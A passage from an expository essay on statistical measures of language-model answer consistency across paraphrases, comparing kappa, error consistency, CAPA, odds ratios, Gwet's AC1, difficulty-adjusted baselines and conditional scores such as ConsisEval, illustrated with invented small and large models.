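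Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by supposing that the second responder copies the first on some share of questions and responds independently on the rest. When the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. The small model behaves as if it copied its result from the first wording to the second on 60% of questions, and the large model as if it did so on 44%.

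Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and images that mixed the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs. On the mixed images, people averaged 0.331 with each other but only 0.068 with ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, was no more consistent with people (0.066) but scored 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The gap has since narrowed. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer models and people.

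### The limits on error consistency

Part of the original gap follows from the accuracies. They limit correctness agreement much as they limit answer agreement, to between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, and these limits carry over to kappa. Geirhos and colleagues also express them in terms of chance agreement, c:

- if c is at least 0.5, kappa lies between (√(2c − 1) − c)/(1 − c) and 1;
- if c is below 0.5, kappa lies between −c/(1 − c) and (1 − √(1 − 2c) − c)/(1 − c).

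For the large model, c is 0.82, so its error consistency can range from −0.11 to 1. The small model's can range from −1 to 1.

The ceiling matters when the accuracies differ, as they did for the line drawings. ResNet-50 recognized 14% of them, while the ten people each recognized between 61% and 96%. At those accuracies, its average error consistency with people could not have exceeded about 0.05, however human its errors were. On the mixed images, the ceiling was about 0.12 if the same answers counted as correct in both calculations, and ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of that. The low values show that the network behaved unlike people, but mainly because it was much less accurate, so they are only weak evidence that its strategy also differed. Geirhos and colleagues write in an appendix that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

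This ceiling rarely matters for paraphrases, because two English wordings of a question usually have similar accuracies, but it does matter for translations. A model that is right on 80% of questions in English and 60% in German cannot have an error consistency above 0.55 between the two. Klein and colleagues prove that if a model is perfect in English and makes any mistakes in German, its error consistency is zero, no matter how many mistakes it makes. If it is perfect in both, its error consistency is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

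Scott's version averages the two accuracies first, which hides the difference between them. Accuracies of 80% and 20% average to 50%, which gives a chance agreement of 50%, but independent responders with those accuracies would agree only 32% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* makes this point with an example in which the two agree on half the questions, but responders with those accuracies can agree on at most 40%. The point still holds at 40%, where Cohen's version gives 0.12 and Scott's gives −0.20.

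### Counting different mistakes as disagreement

Error consistency uses correctness agreement, so it ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose two models get the same 500 questions right out of 1,000 and always choose different wrong options on the other 500. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, although they gave the same answer on only half the questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* illustrates the problem with two models that always give different wrong answers, and gives their error consistency as 1. Both answers count as "wrong" on every question, so the observed agreement is 100%. Strictly, the chance agreement is also 100%, which makes kappa undefined, but kappa is 1 if both models get the same single question right and all the others wrong.

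The paper proposes a replacement, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), and uses it to argue that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones make more similar mistakes. It requires such a measure to adjust for accuracy, treat different wrong answers as disagreement, and use the probabilities that a model gives to the options as well as its final choice. Error consistency meets only the first requirement, and Cohen's, Scott's and Fleiss's measures meet only the second.

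CAPA's observed agreement is the probability that two answers would match if one drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities. For one question, this is

P₁(A)P₂(A) + P₁(B)P₂(B) + ...,

with one term for each option, and CAPA averages this sum over all questions. For chance agreement, write m₁ and m₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and k for the number of options in a question. Then

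chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1).

The first term is chance agreement on the correct option. The second is chance agreement on a wrong option. It assumes that unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so with three wrong options, two independent mistakes match a third of the time. CAPA is kappa computed with these two quantities.

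When only the chosen answers are available, each one gets a probability of 1 and m becomes ordinary accuracy. The last row of the table at the start of the section uses this version. The small model's chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 33.3%, and its kappa is (0.60 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.40. The large model's chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3%, and its kappa is (0.87 − 0.813)/0.187 = 0.30. The two models with 500 shared successes and no matching mistakes score 0.25 instead of 1, and two models that are always wrong in different ways score −0.5.

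For free-text answers, the paper recommends assuming that unrelated mistakes never match, so chance agreement is p₁p₂. If the invented questions were free-text, the same counts would give 0.47 for the small model and 0.32 for the large one.

For paraphrase tests, the version based on chosen answers is a better default than the one based on probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% and each of three wrong options 10%, on every question and under both wordings. Its probabilities are perfectly consistent, but CAPA, which uses those probabilities, is zero because observed and chance agreement are both 52%. CAPA calculates agreement as if the model sampled a new answer for each wording. That suits a system that does sample its answers, but a system that always gives the most likely answer would never change its answer here. Using probabilities does help when two options are nearly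 tied. A model that gives them 49% and 51% under one wording, and 51% and 49% under another, chooses a different answer even though its probabilities have hardly changed.

### The odds ratio gives a different verdict

The large model scores as less consistent than the small one on both accuracy-matched measures. But the odds ratio, another standard measure of association, doesn't support the conclusion that the large model is less consistent after controlling for accuracy.

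When the small model is right on the first wording, it is right on the second 400 times and wrong 100 times, so the odds are 4 to 1. When it is wrong on the first, the odds of being right on the second are 100 to 400, or 1 to 4. The odds are therefore 16 times as high after a success as after a failure, which gives an odds ratio of 16. For the large model, the odds are 850 to 50 (17 to 1) after a success and 50 to 50 (1 to 1) after a failure, so the odds ratio is 17. By this measure, the two models are almost equally consistent, with the large one slightly ahead.

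The odds ratio also adjusts for accuracy. If the results under the two wordings are independent, it is 1 and error consistency is 0, whatever the accuracies. The two measures agree on what independence looks like, but not on how to compare degrees of dependence at different accuracies. If the odds ratio stays at 16 while accuracy rises, error consistency falls:

| Accuracy on both wordings | Odds ratio | Error consistency |
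|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 16 | 0.43 |
| 98% | 16 | 0.19 |

"Adjusted for accuracy" therefore has no single meaning. On the same data, consistency may fall with scale when measured by kappa but not when measured by the odds ratio, and neither result is a mistake. Kappa has the advantage of Klein and colleagues' copying interpretation, and CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers, which the odds ratio doesn't. The odds ratio also becomes infinite if a model never changes from right to wrong or back between wordings. Readers can compute any of these measures if a paper reports the five kinds of count used in the invented example (right on both, right on the first only, right on the second only, wrong with the same answer, wrong with different answers).

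### High agreement and low kappa

Medical researchers have complained for decades that kappa tends to fall when one category dominates. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as one of two paradoxes.

Gwet's analysis shows that kappa can depend on how common a condition is, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two doctors each judge 90% of patients correctly, both among those with the disease and among those without it, and make their errors independently. They are both right on 81% of patients and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% however common the disease is. But Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the patients have the disease, and 0.25 if only 5% do.

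The same calculation applies to language models. Suppose that in each wording, a model correctly answers 90% of the questions it knows the answers to and 10% of the others. Its error consistency is 0.64 if it knows half the answers and 0.25 if it knows 95% of them, even though both rates stay the same. So a drop like the one from 0.60 to 0.44 is not by itself evidence that a larger model is more erratic.

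Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters classify 125 people. They both say "yes" 118 times, disagree seven times and never both say "no". They agree on 94.4% of cases, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this result plainly wrong because the raters seem highly reliable.

His alternative, AC1, assumes that raters either know the right category or pick one at random, and that only the random picks can produce chance agreement. It estimates the amount of random picking from how evenly the ratings are spread, since random picks would fall equally into each category. With two categories and a share p of ratings in one of them, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50% and approaches zero as nearly all ratings fall into one category. In the example, AC1 is 0.94.

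Kappa and AC1 can differ considerably on the same clinical data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. These values fall under "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on a common verbal scale, although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale was made for kappa and does not suit AC1. The labels are coarse even for kappa. In the version that *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* reproduces, the small model's 0.60 and the large model's 0.44 are both "moderate".

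AC1 is a poor choice for separating consistency from accuracy, though it may well be the better choice for doctors who agree about a rare disease. It rises from 0.60 to 0.88 when applied to the invented models' correctness. Under AC1, being right 90% of the time implies that the large model seldom guesses, so expected chance agreement is only 18%, compared with 82% under the accuracy-matched baseline. AC1 therefore keeps most of the effect of accuracy that error consistency removes.

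Gwet's example also looks less paradoxical if the 125 cases are questions and the raters are two wordings. The model answered 118 questions correctly under both wordings and made seven errors, each on a different question. Error consistency is −0.02, which correctly reflects that no errors coincided. But this is very weak evidence about whether the errors are related, because even independent errors this rare would coincide on fewer than 0.1 questions on average. When accuracy is nearly perfect, kappa depends on a handful of errors, so it needs a confidence interval.

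### Tempting wrong answers

CAPA assumes that unrelated mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. In practice, models choose some wrong options much more often than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

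Some of this similarity comes from the models. Two Llama models, one built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But some of it comes from the questions. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that even small models, when wrong, chose the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. Students and language models learn in very different ways, so they probably choose the same option because the option itself is tempting.

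*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, some of the agreement is automatic, because a question that only one model fails would count as 100%.

The assumption matters most for weak models. Chance agreement on wrong answers is the product of the two error rates times the probability that two unrelated mistakes match. The product of the error rates is 25% for the small invented model and 1% for the large one. If unrelated mistakes matched 60% of the time instead of 33%, the small model's answer-level kappa would fall from 0.40 to 0.33, while the large model's would fall from 0.30 to 0.29. The gap between them would shrink by more than half. The 60% figure is probably too high for unrelated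 models because it includes pairs that share data or designs, so the right correction is likely smaller.

This correction may not be desirable for a single model. A model that picks the same tempting wrong option under both wordings is consistent in a sense that matters to its users. The correction only makes sense for testing whether the model is more consistent than the appeal of the options alone would make any model.

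Errors in the answer key can also make a model seem drawn to a particular wrong option, and in this example they affect the strong model more. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions, and these are the 20 on which the large model gave the same "wrong" answer twice. Correcting the key raises its accuracy to 92% and lowers its answer-level kappa from 0.30 to 0.14. Correcting the same number of errors for the small model would lower its kappa only from 0.40 to 0.39.

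### Questions that are hard for everyone

All the accuracy-matched baselines treat every question as equally hard. Real questions differ, and this alone makes unrelated responders fail together.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. A common idea for making critical software safe was to have several teams write the same program independently and let the programs vote, in the hope that they would not fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled how often they would. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, the heart of the model is a function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Two independently written programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaged over inputs this is

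average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what the accuracy-matched baseline expects. The second is extra joint failure that comes only from variation in difficulty. Two unrelated responders who find the same questions hard to the same degree will therefore have an average error consistency of

variance of θ / (average of θ × (1 − average of θ)).

Suppose a test has an easy half and a hard half, and two models with nothing else in common each correctly answer 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. Each model's accuracy is 50%. They are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, and their error consistency is 0.64. That is higher than the small invented model's error consistency with itself.

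Geirhos and colleagues read a kappa above zero as a sign of similar strategies, though they also say that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. That caution is reasonable because systems with different strategies can fail on the same items when those items are hard. Blurred images are hard for any visual system, and a question about an obscure statute is hard for anyone who has not read it.

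Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters for published claims that language models make the same mistakes. They added question difficulty to the baseline with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It predicts the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then measured how much the models' errors still correlated after accounting for these predictions. Their data covered 72 models on about 14,000 questions and 451 models on about 12,000. With difficulty in the baseline, the correlations were much smaller than those from CAPA or from Kim and colleagues' method, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

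*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* concludes that question difficulty doesn't explain much of its trend, because CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions. But variation in difficulty can raise kappa within any group of questions, hard or easy, so this check doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation.

The richer baseline can hide real correlations between models, as Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlations among them nearly vanished because the method treated every shared blind spot as a hard question. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other developers. Similarly, 40 simple income-prediction models of one type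 looked unrelated until Jo and colleagues added models of other types. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so a low score against a rich baseline doesn't show that models are independent.

The consistency of one model with itself is the extreme case, because there are no other models to compare it with. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this with rough estimates. Once it subtracted the average error for each question and run, repeated answers from the same model were practically independent, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. Without that step, the errors in the same answers correlated strongly across questions, with a median over models of between 0.76 and 0.92. A baseline that estimates each question's difficulty from the model's own answers will therefore count nearly all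 of the model's consistency as an effect of the questions.

For a paraphrase test, question difficulty should therefore be estimated from other models' results, using models as varied as possible. This compares the model's agreement with itself to its agreement with unrelated models on the same questions. If other models' results split the 1,000 questions into an easy half and a hard half, as in the example above, the small model's error consistency of 0.60 would be below the 0.64 expected between unrelated models.

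## Condition on right and wrong answers

Many papers account for accuracy by measuring conditional consistency instead of subtracting a chance baseline. Conditional consistency counts only the questions that a model got right, or only those it got wrong. This is meant to keep accuracy from affecting the comparison, because every question in it had the same outcome.

Most published versions of this measure use one or both of two rates. The right-again rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one wording that it also answers correctly in the other. The same-mistake rate is the share of questions it answers incorrectly in both wordings for which it gives the same wrong answer twice.

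| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first wording | 500 | 900 |
| Right on the second wording too | 400 | 850 |
| **Right-again rate** | 80% | 94% |
| Rate for unrelated responses | 50% | 90% |
| Gain, as a share of the possible gain | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Wrong on both wordings | 400 | 50 |
| Same wrong answer both times | 200 | 20 |
| **Same-mistake rate** | 50% | 40% |
| Rate if errors spread evenly over the options | 33% | 33% |
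| Gain, as a share of the possible gain | 0.25 | 0.10 |

### Right once, right again

The right-again rate still depends on accuracy. If a model's responses to the two wordings are unrelated, being right on the first doesn't change its chance of being right on the second, so its right-again rate equals its accuracy on the second wording. The large model would still lead by 90% to 50% even if neither model had any consistency beyond what accuracy produces.

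The small model gains 30 points over its accuracy out of a possible 50, and the large model gains 4.4 out of a possible 10. These shares, 0.60 and 0.44, are also the two models' error consistencies (kappa computed on correctness agreement), and this is no coincidence. Write p for the accuracy on each wording and q for the share of questions right on both. The right-again rate is q/p, so its gain as a share of the possible gain is

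(q/p − p) / (1 − p) = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

When both wordings are equally hard, observed agreement for error consistency is 1 − 2p + 2q and chance agreement is 1 − 2p + 2p². Kappa is therefore (2q − 2p²)/(2p − 2p²), which equals the corrected right-again rate, so that rate adds no information beyond error consistency.

When accuracy differs between versions, the result depends on which version you condition on. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions in English and 60% in German, and every question it gets right in German is also right in English. It is then right in German on 75% of the questions it gets right in English, which is 0.375 of the possible gain over its overall German accuracy. Conditioning on its correct German answers instead gives 100% accuracy in English, which is the full possible gain, or 1. Error consistency is the harmonic mean of the two gains, 0.55. Researchers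 who report only one direction should specify which.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates the chance that a right answer becomes wrong from the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, because the first change lowers accuracy and the second raises it. In the invented example, the small model loses 20% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, while the large model loses 6% and corrects 50%. If responses were unrelated, these rates would be 50% and 50% for the small model, and 10% and 90% for the large one. In both directions, the small model therefore changes its answers 40% as often as it would if responses were unrelated, and the large model 56% as often.

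Lucky guesses are another problem when a test keeps only the cases a model answered correctly. *VisualTrust* (2026) tests whether a false claim written on a video misleads a model. It takes the cases that the model answered correctly without any claim, and counts how often the model switches to a prepared wrong answer when the false claim appears. This excludes errors the model was already making, but a model that picks at random among four options would still switch to the prepared answer a quarter of the time, even if it never read the claim. *VisualTrust* also counts switches to the same wrong answer when the claim on the screen is accurate. This is a useful but imperfect control, because an accurate claim can help the model and so lower the rate of chance switches that the control is meant to measure.

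### Hard problems and their easier versions

The best-known conditional score measures how often a model that solves a hard problem also solves an easier one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 pairs of problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The easy problems came from public benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote harder versions, and people chose the best ones and corrected them. Each easy problem had to require only some of the steps or knowledge needed for the hard one. For example, the easy problem is to count the bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one is to count the windows in those bedrooms if each has two.

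Their consistency score is the probability of solving the easy problem given success on the hard one:

consistency score = sum of P(easy) × P(hard) / sum of P(hard),

where each sum runs over all pairs, and P is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. The score is a weighted average of success rates on the easy problems, and a pair counts for more if the model often solves its hard problem. Yang and colleagues estimated each P by sampling up to 20 answers.

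Of the models tested, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B had the lowest, 51.0%. In coding, models ranked similarly by this score and by accuracy on the hard problems (a rank correlation of 0.80). But even if success on the hard problems were unrelated to success on the easy ones, a stronger model would score higher, because the score would equal its accuracy on the easy problems.

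Yang and colleagues therefore also report a relative score, which places each model between a lower and an upper bound:

relative score = (consistency score − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound).

The lower bound is accuracy on the easy problems. The upper bound assumes that the easy problem is easier by the same amount in every pair. It is computed by adding the average gap between easy and hard accuracy to each P(hard) and using the result in place of P(easy) in the formula.

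Neither bound is a strict limit. A model could in principle fall below the lower bound by doing worst on the easy problems whose hard versions it solves most often. A model can also exceed the upper bound. Suppose it solves half the easy problems every time and the other half never, and solves their hard versions 50% and 0% of the time, respectively. Its consistency score is 100%, but the upper bound is 75%, and its relative score is 200%. Yang and colleagues also derived strict limits, but rejected them because they were sometimes close to 0 and 1.

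With these bounds, the relative score reduces to the covariance of P(easy) and P(hard) divided by the variance of P(hard), which is the slope of the regression of P(easy) on P(hard). A relative score of 80% means that where a model's success rate on the hard problem is 10 points higher, its success rate on the easy one tends to be 8 points higher.

The table gives the coding results for five models. Yang and colleagues did not calculate the gain or its share of the possible gain, but both follow from their figures.

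| | Easy accuracy | Consistency score | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5% | 88.1% | 2.6 | 18% | 34.8% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 81.1% | 85.5% | 4.4 | 23% | 35.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.9% | 84.3% | 10.4 | 40% | 50.2% |
| Llama2-70B | 34.5% | 74.7% | 40.2 | 61% | 81.5% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 12.4% | 43.0% | 30.6 | 35% | 72.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo leads Llama2-70B by 13 points on the consistency score, but the order reverses once the baseline is removed. GPT-4 Turbo failed the easy problem 14.5% of the time overall and 11.9% of the time when it solved the hard one, so success on a hard problem was only very weak evidence that it would solve the easy one. Llama2-70B's failure rate on the easy problem fell from 65.5% overall to 25.3% when it solved the hard one.

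I would not conclude from this that Llama2-70B reasons more coherently. Its successes probably come mostly from pairs where both problems are simple, and variation in difficulty between pairs is enough to produce a large gain. The reversal also depends on the measure. In instruction following, Llama2-70B has the higher share of possible gain (56% to 48%), but GPT-4 Turbo has the higher relative score (85.3% to 69.7%).

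Yang and colleagues found that the consistency score always exceeded accuracy on easy questions, and they suggest that answering hard questions correctly "benefits" answering easy ones. But their formula treats the two answers as independent samples, so getting one right cannot directly help with the other. The higher score shows only that on pairs where a model is more likely to answer the hard question correctly, it also tends to be more likely to answer the easy one correctly.

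Memorized answers can also change the consistency score. The easy problems are public, so a model may have seen them in training, which raises the score. If a model has seen the hard problems, the score falls on average. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) still cites the main finding as evidence that models often fail at seemingly simpler problems, though after solving the harder version, GPT-4 Turbo failed the easier one 12% of the time in coding and 3% in mathematics.

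### Known and unknown facts

Elazar and colleagues divided facts into known and unknown before they compared answers across paraphrases. Each fact had nearly nine wordings on average, and they counted it as known if the model answered at least one of them correctly. The larger BERT model met this standard for 65.7% of the facts. Its answers agreed on 65.2% of paraphrase pairs for known facts and 48.1% for unknown ones. They concluded that models are more consistent when they have the relevant knowledge.

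Accuracy explains this gap. The model was right in every wording for 29.5% of all facts, or about 45% of the known ones, and its answers on those agree by definition. Agreement across all known facts averages 65.2%, so it must be about 37% on the remaining known facts, which is lower than for unknown facts. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages over types of fact. The remaining known facts can't reach full agreement because each has at least one right and one wrong answer, while an unknown fact can if the model always makes the same mistake.

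In the invented example, the same split gives 600 known questions for the small model and 950 for the large one. Answer agreement on these questions is 67% for the small model and 89% for the large one, but unrelated responses with the same accuracies would agree 33% and 82% of the time. Most of the accuracy difference between the models remains when the measure is restricted to known questions.

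"Right at least once" is also a weak test of knowledge when guessing is easy. Faghih and colleagues use the same test for free-text answers, and argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when thousands of answers are plausible. That is reasonable for their questions, but with four options, someone who guesses at random will be right at least once on 44% of questions if each has two wordings, and on 94% if each has ten. Elazar and colleagues restricted their models to a list of possible answers for each type of fact, and a baseline that always gives the most common answer counted as knowing 23.2% of the facts.

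### Wrong twice, wrong in the same way

The same-mistake rate excludes correct answers, so a model can't raise it just by being right more often. The small model's 50% and the large model's 40% are both above the one-in-three baseline for evenly spread mistakes, but the large model's rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 questions.

Kim and colleagues used the same rate to compare different models. The average rates exceeded the baseline for evenly spread mistakes, as did the rates for 97.5% of model pairs on the HELM leaderboard and every pair on the second leaderboard.

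Kim and colleagues then used regression to find what predicts a high rate of shared mistakes. On HELM, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher shared about 5.5 points more of its mistakes with an average partner. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. They take this as a sign that models become more alike as they improve, even when their developers and designs differ.

Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, though. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, using a baseline that kept each model's preferences for certain option letters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 15 questions (67%), compared with 31% expected. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%), compared with 27% expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The expected rates are all close to a third, so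 letter preferences explain little of the agreement.

Preferences for particular wrong answers explain much more of the agreement. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's repeated samples from GPT-4.1 models. For runs in which the most common answer was wrong, they simulated how much the samples would agree under different assumptions. Spreading the mistakes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. Using the model's preferences among wrong answers to each question, estimated from other runs of that question, reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on four-option science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

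Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, repeated mistakes look mostly like independent draws from a fixed set of preferences. Because these preferences are part of a single model's consistency, the result is more useful as an explanation than as a correction.

### A different test for every model

All conditional measures score each model on a different set of questions, because the model's own answers determine which questions count. A baseline for guessing does not fix this flaw. The right-again rate uses 500 questions for the small model and 900 for the large one, while the same-mistake rate uses 400 for the small model and 50 for the large one. A strong model makes few errors, and those tend to be on hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked questions.

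In Elazar and colleagues' results, for example, the BERT-generation models ALBERT-base and RoBERTa-base both had 56.3% agreement on known facts. But 45.8% of the facts counted as known for ALBERT-base and 56.2% for RoBERTa-base, so the equal scores were measured on different sets of facts.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for how much such a selection changes a score. If a measure keeps only the questions that a model got right, then

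score on kept questions − score on all questions = covariance of score and correctness / share of questions kept.

This is an identity, so it needs no assumptions about the model. For the right-again rate, the score is whether the model is right on the second wording. For the small model, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 and selection keeps half the questions, so it adds 30 points. For the large model, the covariance is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 and selection keeps 90% of the questions, so it adds 4.4 points.

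Pan and Pan studied a different property, whether a model's final answer follows from its written reasoning. They changed a step in an arithmetic task and checked whether the answer changed as the new step required. Across 1,000 tasks, GLM-5.3's pass rate was 7.4 points higher on the tasks it had originally answered correctly than on all tasks. Selecting for correct answers raised the score in all four model deployments they tested. This may be because correct answers come from easier tasks, but differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for only 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. Adjusting for that one visible sign of difficulty would therefore have left most of the bias in place.

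Selection can also create a trend in the same-mistake rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong answer key, and every model picks the truly correct option on them. On the other 980, two models make unrelated mistakes that match a third of the time.

| | Each model wrong on half of the 980 | Each model wrong on a tenth of the 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong, sound key | 245 | 9.8 |
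| Questions both get "wrong", faulty key | 20 | 20 |
| Matching mistakes | 101.7 | 23.3 |
| Same-mistake rate | 38% | 78% |

The rate doubles, although the stronger models are no more alike than the weaker ones, because the 20 faulty questions make up a small part of the weak pair's errors but two thirds of the strong pair's. Very tempting wrong options would have a similar effect. These effects could explain some of the trend Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and in how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

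The same thing can happen as models in one family get larger, if the only mistakes that become rarer are those that vary between samples, as Tan and colleagues found. For example, a model might repeat its mistake on 100 questions and vary it on 300. If a larger model fixes 200 of the varying mistakes and changes nothing else, the share of its mistakes that it repeats rises from 25% to 50%, even though it is no more likely to repeat a mistake on any given question.

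Using separate data for selection and measurement solves only part of the problem. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared models' accuracy with how often they changed their answers when the options were reordered. To avoid using the same answers for both, it measured accuracy on a fifth of the questions and answer changes on the rest. The two measures were about as closely related as without the split. Splitting the data removes the effect of shared lucky guesses, but a model that is more accurate on one set of questions is still more accurate on the other.

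### Score the models on the same questions

Models can be compared on a common set of questions, those that both got right on the first wording, but this doesn't remove the effect of accuracy from the right-again rate. Removing it still requires a baseline. In the invented example, the common set contains between 400 and 500 questions, depending on how much the two models' correct answers overlap. Suppose it contains 500, and only 10 of the large model's 50 lost answers are among them, because most of the questions that are hard for the large model are ones that the small model got wrong. The small model still scores 80%, but the large model now scores 98%, so the gap grows from 14 to 18 points even though both are scored on the same questions.

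Restricting the same-mistake rate to a common set of questions discards much more data. The large model got only 50 questions wrong on both wordings, so at least 350 of the small model's 400 drop out. If the two models' errors were unrelated, only about 20 questions would remain.

The set of questions that every model gets wrong becomes small when many models are tested. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed only 160 of more than 12,000 ten-option questions, or about 1.3%. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong option on each question would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual shares were spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer. The comparison is fair because every model is scored on the same questions, but the result applies only to questions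 that all the models get wrong.

Real differences between models are also harder to detect with fewer questions. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, ran one expensive model on 70 questions and others on up to 1,050. Of the 55 pairs of models, 35 differed significantly when compared on all the questions the pair shared, but only 15 did when compared on the 70 questions common to every model.

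Comparing models two at a time keeps more questions than comparing them all at once. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares models in pairs so that adding a third model can't change the result for the first two. But each comparison may use different questions, so if model A beats B and B beats C, A doesn't necessarily beat C.

Another option is to group questions by how hard they are for all the models together. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) sorted 200 questions this way, using the average success of four models over repeated runs. On the hard questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and were consistently wrong in 52 of them (85%). Much of this follows from the grouping, since a question counted as hard only if fewer than 40% of all runs succeeded. Three of the four models were slightly less accurate on these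 questions when they were consistent, but this difference disappeared under more lenient marking. Still, this method gives every model the same questions within each group and discards none.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case where possible, which is often better than discarding some. Error consistency already does this for paraphrases, because it uses all 1,000 questions. Multiplying the same-mistake rate by the share of questions wrong on both wordings gives the share of all questions on which a model repeats a mistake. This is 40% × 50% = 20% for the small model and 5% × 40% = 2% for the large one.

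Researchers can then split the difference between these two figures into its causes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* does this for stereotyped answers to questions that give too little information to answer. Fine-tuning changed how often the model answered, so the stereotyped share of its answers came from a different set of questions each time. Across 17 comparisons, changes in how often the model answered moved the overall rate of stereotyped answers by between −13.4 and +1.5 points, while changes in the stereotyped share never moved it by more than half a point.

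For the invented models, the same split is

change in repeated mistakes = 50% × (5% − 40%) + 5% × (40% − 50%) = −17.5 − 0.5 = −18 points.

Almost all of the drop comes from the large model being wrong on both wordings less often, and its lower same-mistake rate accounts for only half a point.

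## Compare a model with others of equal accuracy

Another way to separate consistency from accuracy is to compare a model with others of equal accuracy. These can be real models or hypothetical ones whose right answers fall at random across the test. The hypothetical comparison comes from research on contrast sets, which use a strict form of consistency.

### Bundles that a model must get entirely right

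A contrast set is a group of questions that differ only slightly but usually have different right answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to questions from ten existing tests. They might change a few phrases in a negative film review to make it positive, or replace "earlier" with "later" in a question about a war. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as a word that usually appears in negative reviews, can answer the original correctly and the edited version incorrectly. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every question correctly, including the original.

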